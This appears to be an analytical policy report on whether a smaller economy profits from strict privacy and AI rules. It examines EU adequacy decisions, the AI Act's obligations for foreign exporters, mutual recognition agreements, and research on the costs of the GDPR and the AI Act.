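A gravity model gives an average effect over all recognised countries. To estimate the effect on each country, Ferracane and colleagues used the synthetic control method. For each recognised country, they took a group of similar countries without recognition and found the weighted mix whose digital trade and income best matched that country's in the years before its decision. If the mix tracks the country closely until the decision and then diverges from it, the gap is an estimate of the decision's effect. As a check, they pretended that each country in the comparison group had received recognition instead, to see whether gaps of the same size appeared by chance.

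The study compared each of three countries that won EU recognition with a "twin" drawn from other countries. For Argentina, recognized in 2003, the twin came from other Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. For New Zealand, whose decision took effect in 2013, it came from English-speaking countries around the Indian and Pacific Oceans. For Israel, recognized in 2011, it came from English-speaking countries anywhere except the United States and Canada.

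Argentina's total digital trade was no higher than its twin's. Argentina's trade with recognised countries other than the United States kept rising, while its trade with the United States fell below the twin's. Recognition seems to have changed whom Argentina traded with rather than how much. New Zealand's trade also moved towards recognised countries, including the United States, and its total rose only slightly. Israel gained on every measure, and its gain in total digital trade was more than three times New Zealand's.

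Of the results in this literature, Israel's comes closest to showing that a country sold more because of recognition. Israel also had an unusually strong technology industry, close ties to the United States and a location near Europe, so it had plenty to sell once the paperwork was no longer needed. It is hard to judge how much of the gap recognition caused, because Israeli technology firms were growing for many other reasons in the 2010s and a blend of English-speaking countries isn't an obvious stand-in for Israel. Argentina's twin is hard to match well because only eight years of data precede the country's decision, and they end with the economic collapse of 2001–2002.

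### Argentina and Uruguay over a longer period

In May 2026 a partly different team, Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, re-examined Latin America in *International Regulatory Cooperation and Services Trade*, using a gravity model with newer methods for estimating effects that change over time. They found that recognition raised exports of digitally deliverable services to other recognised countries by around 28% for Argentina and 11% for Uruguay, which was missing from the earlier data. The effect could take five years or more to develop fully.

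These much larger numbers are not directly comparable with the 7–9% estimate, which is an average across countries and includes electronics. They cover only one country's services exports and, most importantly, only sales to one group of partners. If Argentina sold a fifth of these services to recognised countries, a 28% rise there would increase its total by at most 5.6%, and not at all if the new customers replaced old ones. The synthetic twin suggests that much of the rise was replacement. The two studies therefore agree reasonably well that Argentina traded more with recognised countries, with little sign of more trade overall.

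The findings agree less on the club effect, which the 14-decision study did not find outside trade with the United States. Argentina may have gained more than the other countries, which an average could hide. The slow build-up of the effect could also explain part of the difference. Japan had only two years of data after its decision, one of them during the pandemic, which is far too short for an effect that takes five years to build up.

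The delay matters for politics as well as statistics. A government that passes a privacy law, spends two years negotiating and then waits five for the trade to arrive will probably have left office before anyone can say whether the policy worked. Its exporters start paying for compliance in the first year. (The costs of the GDPR itself are a separate question, on which there is much more evidence.)

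Argentina and Uruguay did gain in another way. Their reforms helped other Latin American countries develop data protection standards, and the region now has its own recognition arrangements, some of them built around the EU's decisions. These changes may be good for privacy, and they give exporters more places to send data, but they also let neighbours acquire the same advantage.

### Which countries get recognised

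A government is more likely to seek an adequacy decision if it already has firms that want to process European data, and the EU is more likely to grant one to a friendly country. Either tendency could make recognition look more useful than it is. Ferracane and colleagues reply that the Commission's justice department decides for reasons largely unrelated to trade, and that recognised countries' digital trade was not growing faster than other countries' before the decisions.

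The absence of an earlier trend is a fair defence against the charge that the Commission picked countries whose exports were already growing. It is weaker when a government seeks recognition as part of a wider plan. Kenya, for example, links its talks with the EU to its ambition to export more digital services. If it also trains call-centre staff and improves its internet connections, exports could grow after the decision without any earlier trend, and a gravity model would attribute some of the growth from those measures to recognition.

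The larger problem for premise 3 is that strict privacy laws and EU recognition don't reliably go together. Many countries have privacy laws modelled on the GDPR, but only a small subset of them have adequacy decisions. The United States has no comprehensive privacy law of that kind, yet the Commission has approved three arrangements with it. The Commission accepted a scheme in which individual companies certify that they follow certain principles, rather than judging American law as a whole. About 4,500 companies relied on Safe Harbor, and more than 5,300 signed up to its successor, Privacy Shield. No smaller economy got this treatment. They all needed a comprehensive privacy law to be recognized, and having one did not guarantee recognition.

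The case for legislating depends partly on the chance of EU recognition. As a rough example, suppose a country trades $1 billion a year in digital goods and services with the EU, and recognition would raise that by 8%, or $80 million. If the chance of recognition is one in four when parliament votes, the expected gain is $20 million of extra trade a year. Only part of that would be exports, and a smaller part would be profit. The country would bear the compliance costs even if the Commission never opened talks.

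ITIF makes the related complaint that the process is opaque and inconsistent. Argentina won recognition even though European regulators had raised concerns about weaknesses in its law. ITIF also argues that the EU has never examined Israeli surveillance as closely as American surveillance. Regulators found gaps in New Zealand's rules on passing data to third countries but decided that these would have little practical effect, given the country's distance from Europe and the size and nature of its economy.

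ITIF cites these as examples of bias against the United States, and its account is as much lobbying as analysis. But if its facts are right, the New Zealand case should interest smaller economies, because being small and far away helped it win adequacy. The case doesn't help the argument for strict rules, since the EU approved all three countries that Ferracane and colleagues studied individually, even though its reviews found shortcomings.

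### What the courts did to the American arrangements

The EU's Court of Justice can also overturn a decision by the Commission. In 2015, after a complaint by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems against Facebook, the court struck down Safe Harbor because it did too little to limit American authorities' access to Europeans' data. Companies got four months to switch to other legal tools. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in July 2016, but the court struck it down in July 2020, finding that American surveillance powers were disproportionate and that Europeans had no adequate way to seek redress.

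Both rulings concerned what intelligence agencies were allowed to do, not how companies treated their customers. A firm could have followed every principle it signed up to and still lost its legal basis overnight. An exporter in a smaller economy bears the same risk and cannot remove it through compliance.

The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, is also under threat. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices the framework, need not be independent of the president. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US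 Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the agency's independence, and calls for the decision's withdrawal. The group has a stake in the outcome, and the framework was still on the European Commission's list in September 2026, but the group's argument is serious.

If the framework falls, recognised countries may lose the gains they made in trade with the United States. Nobody knows how large that loss would be. The three years without an EU-US arrangement after Privacy Shield ended would have been a good test, but the trade data that Ferracane and colleagues used stop in 2020.

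Recognition has been steadier for smaller economies. Every one that won it since 2000 still had it in September 2026, and in January 2024 the Commission confirmed the eleven oldest decisions after a review. But the Commission has to review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it. Britain's expires in December 2031 unless the Commission renews it, according to CADE's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions enabling personal data flows*, and the review before then will examine whether British law still matches EU standards. A British government that wanted lighter privacy rules would have to weigh them against losing free data flows from the EU. Argentina faces pressure from the United States as well as the EU. In February 2026 it signed a trade agreement that commits it to treat the United States as adequate, a pledge it first made in 2025, according to Digital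 Policy Alert's *United States and Argentina signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment*.

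## Whether AI rules can earn the same recognition

The EU has no equivalent of an adequacy decision for AI. The AI Act does not let the Commission exempt a country's firms because it judges that country's AI rules good enough. A smaller economy has to seek narrower kinds of recognition, mainly through trade treaties, technical standards and agreements on product testing.

### Strict law at home earns no exemption

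The EU AI Act applies to foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU, regardless of their home law. It also covers AI whose output is used in the EU, so a New Zealand company can't avoid the Act by running its software in Wellington and emailing the results to Berlin.

The amended text of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains only one exception that depends on a foreign country's own safeguards. It covers foreign public authorities that use AI while cooperating with European police and courts, not commercial exporters.

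The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, allows the Commission to relax some of the AI Act's requirements for AI inside regulated products where EU product law already protects people at least as well. This applies only to EU law, so a New Zealand law that protected people just as well would not count.

### One exporter's path to the EU market

Suppose New Zealand had an AI law as demanding as the EU's, and a 20-person company in Wellington made software for ranking job applicants. The EU AI Act treats ranking applicants as a high-risk use. The EU's adequacy decision for New Zealand lets a German employer send CVs to the company without special contracts, but the decision doesn't cover the software.

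Most of the work is building and documenting the system. *European Union AI Act*, the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's guide for exporters, lists human oversight, cybersecurity and a quality management system among the duties. The company then carries out its conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, makers of hiring software assess themselves, with no outside body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company mainly checks its own quality system and technical documents against the Act.

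A non-EU company also has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it sells there (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*). The requirement exists because European authorities need someone within reach who can supply information about the system (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*). The New Zealand regulator can't fill that role, however strict it is.

| Step | Could a matching home law save work? |
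|---|---|
| Decide whether the system is high-risk | Partly, if both laws use the same categories |
| Manage risks, check data, design for human oversight | Yes |
| Write technical documents and set up a quality system | Yes |
| Assess the system against the Act | Partly, since a home audit can supply evidence |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | No |
| Sign the EU declaration, add the CE mark (the label for products that meet EU law) and register the system | No |
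| Monitor the system after sale | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to European authorities | No |

The savings in the table are smaller than they look. Suppose the work that both laws require costs $150,000 and the EU-only steps cost $50,000. The Wellington company then spends only $50,000 more to enter Europe, because it has already spent $150,000 to sell at home. But a rival in a country with no AI law would spend the same $200,000 in total, and would spend it only if it decided to sell in Europe. The home law makes the exporter spend most of the money sooner, and it also makes New Zealand firms with no European customers spend $150,000.

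The lower cost of entry could still raise exports. A company that expected to earn $100,000 in Europe before compliance costs would stay out if entry cost $200,000. It would enter if it had already spent $150,000 of that complying with rules at home and had only $50,000 left to spend. Exports would rise, but the company would have spent $200,000 on compliance to earn $100,000.

A government could save exporters a significant amount of money without making anything compulsory, by paying for things that many firms can share, such as document templates, test data and advisers who know the EU's rules.

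### What the postponement did to early compliers

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to start in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Commission had proposed tying the rules' start date to when technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. In the text of the amendments, the Council of the EU says late standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

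Suppose the Wellington company had prepared for August 2026 and expected to win $100,000 a year in contracts from slower rivals. Waiting 16 months for the first year's money is a modest loss, since at 10% interest it reduces the present value of that $100,000 to about $88,000. The larger problem is staying compliant in the meantime. If that costs $40,000 a year, the company spends about $53,000 before the new date, while its rivals spend nothing and can undercut it.

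The advantage will arrive gradually after the December 2027 deadline, because a rival that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Hiring software changes often, so most rivals will probably lose this protection within a few years, but they can choose when.

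A firm that complies early may also have to redo some of its work. Orrick reports that the Commission now has to ask European standards bodies for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law. The final standards could require something different from the earlier drafts the firm used to prepare its paperwork.

Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, warns companies against using the delay as a reason to wait, because the duties haven't changed and take a long time to prepare for. So some of the head start remains. But a smaller economy that had timed its strict law to match the EU's original date would now be making its firms pay for preparation that European customers don't yet require.

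### Testing bodies outside the EU

Some AI systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to check products before sale. The maker of a biometric system can do its own assessment only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, European standards that count as evidence of compliance with EU law. AI in a medical device follows the procedure in medical device law, and if that procedure involves a notified body, the same body also checks the AI requirements.

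Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a testing body in a non-EU country may do this work only if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. These conditions don't include a strict AI law at home, and such a law would not satisfy them by itself.

No such agreement for AI appears to exist, though Canada seems to be closest to one. In the *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership Council* (Government of Canada, 2025), Canada and the EU planned to "launch exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of conformity assessments for AI products. They might do this through a protocol to CETA, their trade agreement, but the text published by Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, limits the protocol to listed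 categories of goods. In March 2026, the ministry was still describing the protocol as an opportunity for closer cooperation (Global Affairs Canada, 2026).

Canada can hold these talks without an AI statute because the protocol concerns the competence of testers. European co-operation for Accreditation's *Canada and the European Union strengthen accreditation partnership* explains that recognised bodies on each side certify products to the other side's technical requirements. A Canadian laboratory would therefore check an AI product against EU law, whatever Canadian law required. This could help Canada sell testing services, and Canadian manufacturers would not need to use a European tester, but it gives the Canadian government no reason to pass stricter rules.

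The Wellington company would gain nothing from an Article 39 agreement, because it does its own conformity assessment. That could change, since the Commission has the power to require outside assessment for hiring software and other stand-alone systems. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) question whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI systems in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, so the current division between self-assessment and outside checks may not last.

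### What Switzerland lost in 2021

Switzerland has a stronger deal with the EU than Canada does. Under the Swiss-EU mutual recognition agreement, a product on the market in either Switzerland or the EU can be sold in the other without additional administrative procedures (Swiss Federal Council, *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*, 2026). The agreement covers 20 product sectors and depends on Swiss rules matching the EU's. It is probably the closest equivalent in product law to an adequacy decision.

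Switzerland's mutual recognition agreement with the EU stopped covering medical devices on 26 May 2021, when new EU device rules took effect. Switzerland had rewritten its own rules to match, but the EU declined to update the agreement during a dispute over a broader treaty. The Swiss government abandoned the treaty talks the same day. Swiss manufacturers then had the same status as those in any other non-EU country. They had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels, and any that relied on a Swiss certifier needed new certificates.

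Swiss Medtech, the industry association, estimated the cost at 114 million francs at first and 75 million francs a year afterwards. The association wanted the agreement restored, so it had a reason to choose high figures, and they cover administrative work rather than lost sales. Still, the estimate isolates the value of recognition unusually well, because Swiss devices were as safe as before and Swiss law was as strict. It also suggests what a non-EU AI company should expect, since appointing a European representative is one of the steps the AI Act requires of the Wellington company.

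A new package of agreements between Switzerland and the EU would update their mutual recognition agreement. *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), from the European industry association MedTech Europe, noted in March that both sides still had to ratify the package and that a Swiss public vote was likely. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Content of the package Switzerland-EU (Bilaterals III)* describes new institutional elements meant to keep the recognition agreement up to date. In return, Switzerland would adopt the relevant EU product rules as they change. Recognition on these terms depends on having the same rules as the EU, and stricter rules would bring no extra access.

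Even the Swiss agreement doesn't cover the AI Act. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence an update* points out that Swiss manufacturers will have to meet the high-risk requirements separately, even for products already assessed under the current agreement. Switzerland considered copying the Act. CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention* judged that this could ease access to the EU market but would increase the regulatory burden, and named a separate recognition agreement for AI as a possible extra measure. According to Homburger's *Swiss AI Regulation*, the government decided to amend existing laws instead of passing a Swiss AI Act.

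Switzerland's dealings with Britain after Brexit show how slowly governments extend recognition, even between rich countries that had both been following EU product rules. The Swiss government lists three of the 20 sectors as covered by their 2019 trade agreement and five more by a 2022 agreement.

### Trade law, standards and digital agreements

World trade law limits how governments grant recognition but doesn't require them to grant it. Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, lets a government recognise one foreign country's standards or licences and not another's. A government that does so must notify the WTO, give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate comparable terms, and not use recognition to discriminate between countries. If the EU recognised Canadian AI auditors under this article, it would have to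 give New Zealand a chance to negotiate comparable terms, but it wouldn't have to agree to them.

Even those duties are weak in practice. Adequacy decisions look very much like recognition under Article VII, yet the EU has never notified the WTO of one. India has complained at the WTO that the Commission can't explain exactly what a country must do to qualify. No WTO panel has ruled on what the article's key terms mean, so a smaller economy that brought a case over AI would have to pay to test the law.

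For goods, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade goes a little further. Governments must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are equivalent to their own, so the importing government decides. Recital 127 of the EU's AI Act refers to this agreement and urges the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for AI. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, and the Commission has no deadline.

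International technical standards bind nobody unless a law or contract refers to them. The hospital's second supplier held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, but that certificate gives no legal right to sell in Europe. A harmonised European standard is more useful because following it creates a legal presumption that a company meets the requirements the standard covers. The Wellington company can follow such a standard without a local law. The New Zealand government could help by sending experts to the committees that write the standards, or by matching local tests to foreign ones, as Singapore has done with its voluntary tests.

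Digital trade agreements have started to mention AI, but the duties they impose are weak. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, the parties "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for AI and to take international principles into account. A government can meet that commitment with voluntary guidance. The commitment doesn't oblige one party to accept another's audits, so under it a strict law gives exporters no advantage over a mild one.

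Canada and the EU concluded negotiations on a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026 but had not yet signed it. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) highlights data flows, electronic contracts and signatures, and online consumer protection. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* emphasises Canada's freedom to regulate areas such as privacy and cybersecurity. Neither announcement mentions accepting the other side's AI assessments. The EU imported €8.6 billion of digitally delivered services from Canada in 2025, and most of the Canadian sellers probably have more to gain from secure data flows than from an AI clause.

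## What strict digital rules have cost firms and investors

Premise 4 is that strict rules earn a country more than they cost. Foreign governments give exporters little credit for a strict AI law at home, so the gains are likely to be modest, and the premise holds only if the costs are even smaller.

The best evidence on costs comes from the GDPR, which companies have had to obey since May 2018. Research on the AI Act mostly measures reactions to its announcement, because its duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

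### Profits under the GDPR

A 2022 working paper, summarised on the economics site VoxEU, estimated that the GDPR cut profits by 8% and sales by 2% at companies that targeted European consumers. The version later published in a journal, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), found much smaller effects. Profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms with high exposure to the EU, and sales didn't measurably change. When manufacturing and mining firms were included, there was no significant effect on either.

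The GDPR applies to any company that targets consumers in the EU, including foreign ones. Frey and Presidente therefore studied 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU, from 2011 to 2020. They had no data on how much each firm sold in Europe. Instead, for each industry in each country, they used trade tables to calculate the share of consumer sales that went to EU households in 2010. This measure is rough because a software firm counts as exposed if its country's software industry sold a lot to Europeans, even if the firm itself never had a European customer.

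Frey and Presidente use a version of difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. Suppose profits rise by 3% at exposed firms after 2018 and by 5% at similar firms with few European customers. The estimated effect of the law is a fall of 2 percentage points, because the 5% stands in for what would have happened to the exposed firms without it. The estimate can be wrong if the groups were already on different trends, or if something else affected only one of them at the same time. Frey and Presidente found no significant gap between the groups before 2017, by which time firms were probably already preparing for the law. They also found no effect in mining or manufacturing when each was considered separately. They still do not call the link causal.

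The accounts suggest that the money went on one-off expenses, which rose by about 23%, and staff costs, which rose by about 11%. Day-to-day operating expenses didn't change, and the effect on profits faded within about a year of enforcement. This looks like a fixed cost, one that doesn't grow with sales. A company has to build a system for recording consent whether it has a thousand customers or a million, and once the system exists, using it for another customer costs almost nothing.

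Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, and the evidence mostly fits that. When Frey and Presidente measured size by number of employees, profits fell about 2 percentage points more at small firms than at large ones, but they found no difference when they measured size by sales. Their data include too few small and young firms to settle whether small firms lost more. An earlier version of the study, as described on VoxEU, found that small IT companies lost about twice as much profit as the average firm, while the largest technology companies had no significant loss.

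Firms outside the EU also lost about 2% of their profits if their industry bought a lot of technology from European suppliers. Frey and Presidente think the GDPR worked like a tax on data, and that European suppliers passed the cost on to their customers. If a smaller economy's AI developers did the same with their compliance costs, foreign buyers would pay more, and some would switch to suppliers elsewhere.

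The bank Citi funded the study, but the results are milder than those of the working paper that critics of the GDPR would prefer to cite. In a wider review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) concluded that research had "largely—though not universally" found harm to firms, along with some improvements in privacy.

### American investors pulled back

European start-ups rely heavily on American venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* whether the GDPR made those funds more cautious. They used 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare start-ups in 24 European countries, including Britain, with start-ups in the United States.

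After enforcement began, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to the American comparison group, and the amount invested in them fell by about 13%. The lead investor usually puts in the most money and does most of the vetting. Deals led by European investors fell by less, and that drop was only weakly statistically significant. The table shows the changes in the number of deals, converted from the regression results.

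| Type of European start-up or deal | Led by US investors | Led by EU investors |
|---|---|---|
| All deals | −21% | −13% |
| Start-ups that depend on data | −25% | −14% |
| Other start-ups | −15% | −9% |
| Start-ups raising venture capital for the first time | −23% | −14% |
| Repeat investments by an earlier lead investor | −16% | −9% |

Investors were most cautious about companies they didn't already know. An American fund that had already led a round in a Berlin company had less to learn about how the GDPR affected that company. A fund considering a new company had to judge whether the product complied, what a fix would cost and how the courts would interpret an untested law. Many funds responded by joining deals led by European investors. The distance between start-ups and their lead investors shrank by about 14%.

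The pullback was largest, at up to 26%, in the first ten months and had eased to about 15% by the end of 2019. Jia and colleagues put the loss at more than $1.58 billion a year. That figure is uncertain because they applied an estimated 10% fall, which was only weakly statistically significant, to the average monthly amount that deals with American investors brought each European country. Two of the four authors had support from Data Catalyst, a think tank that works on data policy.

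Comparing Europe with the United States can also overstate Europe's loss. If a fund backs a company in Boston instead of one in Paris, Europe loses one deal and the United States gains one, so the gap between them grows by two. Johnson names the lack of a suitable control group as one of the main difficulties in studying the GDPR.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper with some different authors, compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, and subtracts one difference from the other. This "triple difference" removes the effect of anything that hurt all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. The paper found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones, in the European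 industries most exposed to the GDPR. Deals that moved from Europe to the United States could still inflate this estimate.

For exports, losing American lead investors may matter more than losing their money. Lead investors often bring advice and contacts in their home market, so a start-up without an American one may find it harder to sell in the United States.

### How shareholders reacted to the AI Act

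Economists can't yet measure what the AI Act's high-risk duties cost, but they can estimate what investors expected. They do this with event studies, which examine share prices around the day news came out. If a company's shares normally rise as much as the market, but rise 2% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, the extra 1.5 percentage points are an estimate of what the news was worth to shareholders.

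*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, applies this method to April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. Companies that had both a deeper presence in the EU and faster growth in AI hiring earned higher returns than others. The paper attributes this to their "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience with EU regulation that would help them deal with the new law. The pattern was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies that had complied with similar rules before.

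This finding compares companies with one another, so it does not show that strict rules raise the value of AI companies. The result would look the same if the proposal had reduced the value of every AI company but hurt the experienced ones least. Share prices may also have already reflected some of the news, because the Commission had published a White Paper on AI in February 2020.

Jurisdictional capital favours incumbents, though not necessarily big ones. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the higher returns. A mid-sized firm that has sold medical software in Germany for ten years might have plenty of this capital, while a much larger company from outside Europe might have little and a new entrant has none. Companies with this capital also raised the EU share of their revenue when their competitors were less established there, which suggests that some of their gain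 came at the expense of outsiders.

For the EU, that at least benefits firms already doing business there, but a smaller economy's exporters are mostly outsiders. The study's best support for strict rules in a smaller economy is its finding that earlier compliance experience strengthened the effect, so firms used to a demanding law at home might find the EU's law easier. Nobody has tested whether shareholders or customers value experience gained under New Zealand's law in the same way. A New Zealand firm would also get little jurisdictional capital from its own regulator if few foreign competitors wanted to sell in New Zealand.

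### Health devices and patents after the announcement

In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compared regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture funding for AI-enabled health devices before and after the Act was announced, over a six-year period. They found no lasting, statistically significant change in any of their data sources except one from the OECD, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries.

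That is useful evidence against the claim that the announcement alone drove health AI out of Europe, but weaker evidence about the law itself. Medical devices take years to develop, so many of the products that regulators approved soon after 2021 were already in development when the Commission proposed the law.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a paper published by the London School of Economics, uses 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare the EU with the United States before and after the GDPR, the AI Act and the Green Deal, the EU's package of climate laws. Patents did not fall in absolute terms after any of these measures. In core AI technologies, EU applications were 98% higher in 2021 than their 2016–2020 average, while American ones were 79% higher.

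The AI result provides almost no evidence about the Act's effect, because 2021 is the only year after the proposal in that comparison, and companies filing patents in 2021 had mostly done the research earlier. The EU was also spending money on the same technologies. Tomić and Dragičević could not separate the effects of the EU's industrial policy from those of its regulation because the two moved together so closely. They also compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries, the method used for Argentina and Israel in the research on adequacy decisions, and found no statistically significant effect from any of the three laws.

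The GDPR is the researchers' clearest test of regulation alone, since no large subsidy programme came with it. Patents in privacy technology grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, a rough sign of quality, growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. The researchers suggest that a strict law may have discouraged weak patents more than strong ones. But this filter could also favour Europe simply because its countries are small and close together, so a French-German team counts as international while a team from Texas and California doesn't.

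By one estimate, regulation accounts for only about 2% of the gap between EU and American research spending as a share of GDP. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each account for far more. The shares for all six factors add up to about 155%, though, so they can't be read as parts of a whole. The 2% also rests on an OECD index of how strictly governments regulate product markets in general, which is a poor measure of AI or privacy rules. The estimate does support the narrower claim that Europe would probably still trail the United States in research spending if it had lighter rules.

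Tomić and Dragičević also dispute that Europe's AI talent is draining to America. They counted patents by where the inventor and the owner lived or were based, and found that between 2018 and 2022 European owners held 22 to 47 more patents a year from American inventors than American owners held from European inventors. They read this as talent flowing to Europe. But the same numbers would appear if European companies chose to run their AI labs in the United States, which is close to what critics of European regulation fear.

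### Announcements are a poor guide to enforcement

Jia and colleagues' findings on the GDPR are a reason to be careful with all the AI Act evidence. They looked separately at the period after the EU enacted the GDPR in April 2016 and the period after enforcement began two years later. Enactment had no significant effect on transatlantic investment. Almost all of the damage appeared once the law took effect and companies had to decide what compliance meant, so someone who had studied only the announcement would have concluded that investors didn't mind the law.

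Shareholders' reactions could also overstate the cost, because they may imagine the worst when rules are announced, while the final rules may be milder or come with help for small firms. The April 2021 proposal also came before ChatGPT and before the EU added duties for general-purpose AI models, so shareholders were reacting to a different law from the one companies now face.

Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that announcing strict rules and then postponing them would damage the EU's credibility without giving it the capital or scale it needs. A smaller economy that did the same might make investors cautious and lead firms to shelve products, without gaining the reputation the rules were meant to bring.

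### A survey of small developers

Small firms report bigger problems than the patent data show. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), a Semafor news story, describes a survey in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said they had delayed products because of regulation, compared with 44% of small American ones. About a third of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply.

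The App Association, a trade group, commissioned the survey from the polling firm TechnoMetrica, which questioned more than 1,000 small firms. According to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*, more than half of the group's estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020 came from Apple, which has fought the EU over its digital rules. The survey relies on self-reports from people with a reason to complain, and the group campaigns for lighter regulation.

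In the survey, 44% of small American developers blamed regulation for delays, even though America has no federal AI law like the EU's. The European figure is about 14 points higher, and that gap is the most that stricter European rules could explain. The AI Act doesn't account for all of it, because the survey combines the EU with Britain, which has no AI act, and respondents were also dealing with privacy and competition law.

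The App Association calculated the survey's headline cost of $109,000 to $375,000 a year for the average firm; firms didn't report it directly. The calculation appears to contain a serious mistake. To estimate the savings that firms lost by waiting for new AI models, the association multiplied a firm's annual operating expenses of $1.75 million by the share of firms that save money with AI, the share facing delays, the share of savings that depend on the delayed models and the share that firms can't recover in other ways. It never multiplied by how much AI saves, so the calculation assumes that AI would otherwise have saved these firms all of their operating costs. The same survey puts the median saving at 8.9%. Including that figure would cut the loss from a year's delay from $313,000 to about $28,000.

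### The same cost on fewer sales

Most of this research concerns the EU, whose firms can sell to 450 million people under one set of rules. A firm in a smaller economy has fewer customers at home across whom to spread a fixed cost. If a law required a company with $1 million in annual sales to spend $150,000 on documents, testing and legal advice, that would take 15% of its revenue for the year.

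The case for strict rules depends on exports because they can spread the cost over more sales. If the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar it sells abroad, it needs $750,000 of additional exports to recover the $150,000, so its total sales have to rise by 75% to break even on the law. A company that would have done the same work for the EU anyway needs less export growth.

The fixed costs seen under the GDPR would probably weigh more heavily on firms in smaller economies. One-off expenses rose for firms outside the EU that could spread them over European customers, and small firms seem to have suffered more. In Canada, 85% of technology firms have fewer than ten employees, so most of them would be among the hardest hit. The effect faded within a year, but that helps established firms more than start-ups, which may run out of money sooner.

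Tomić and Dragičević's more positive results probably apply less well to smaller economies. The EU paired the AI Act with a €43 billion programme for computer chips and a large research budget. Few smaller economies could match that, so they can't assume their patents would grow as Europe's did.

Strict rules can also limit firms' access to suppliers' AI products, and that risk depends on market size. In 2024, Meta and Apple held back some AI features from the EU and blamed its rules. In a survey by The App Association, six in ten small firms in the EU and Britain reported late access to the newest AI models. If companies will delay a launch in a market that large, they may skip a market of five million people. A local developer who builds on those models would then have to compete abroad with older tools.

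Investors have fixed costs too. An American fund that pays a lawyer to explain the GDPR can use the advice for start-ups in every EU country. If New Zealand wrote its own AI law, the fund would pay for separate advice that it could use on only a handful of deals a year, and it might decide not to invest there. A New Zealand law that closely followed the EU's would spare the fund most of that expense, but it would offer investors nothing they couldn't get in the EU.

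## Whether firms leave

Premise 5 is that firms stay in a country with strict AI rules, or move there because of them. Companies often warn governments that the opposite will happen. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of this view, OpenAI has said that "regulatory arbitrage", in which firms move to wherever the rules are lightest, will push AI development towards places with little oversight. Many founders also tell pollsters that they might leave, but far fewer do, and those who do seem to move mostly for other reasons.

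### What founders say

In autumn 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, the German organisation appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 companies developing AI in six EU countries. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) reports that 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU, but later puts the figure at about 12%. The figures probably differ because respondents could choose several answers. Eighteen companies are 16% of the 113 respondents but only about 13% of the 142 answers.

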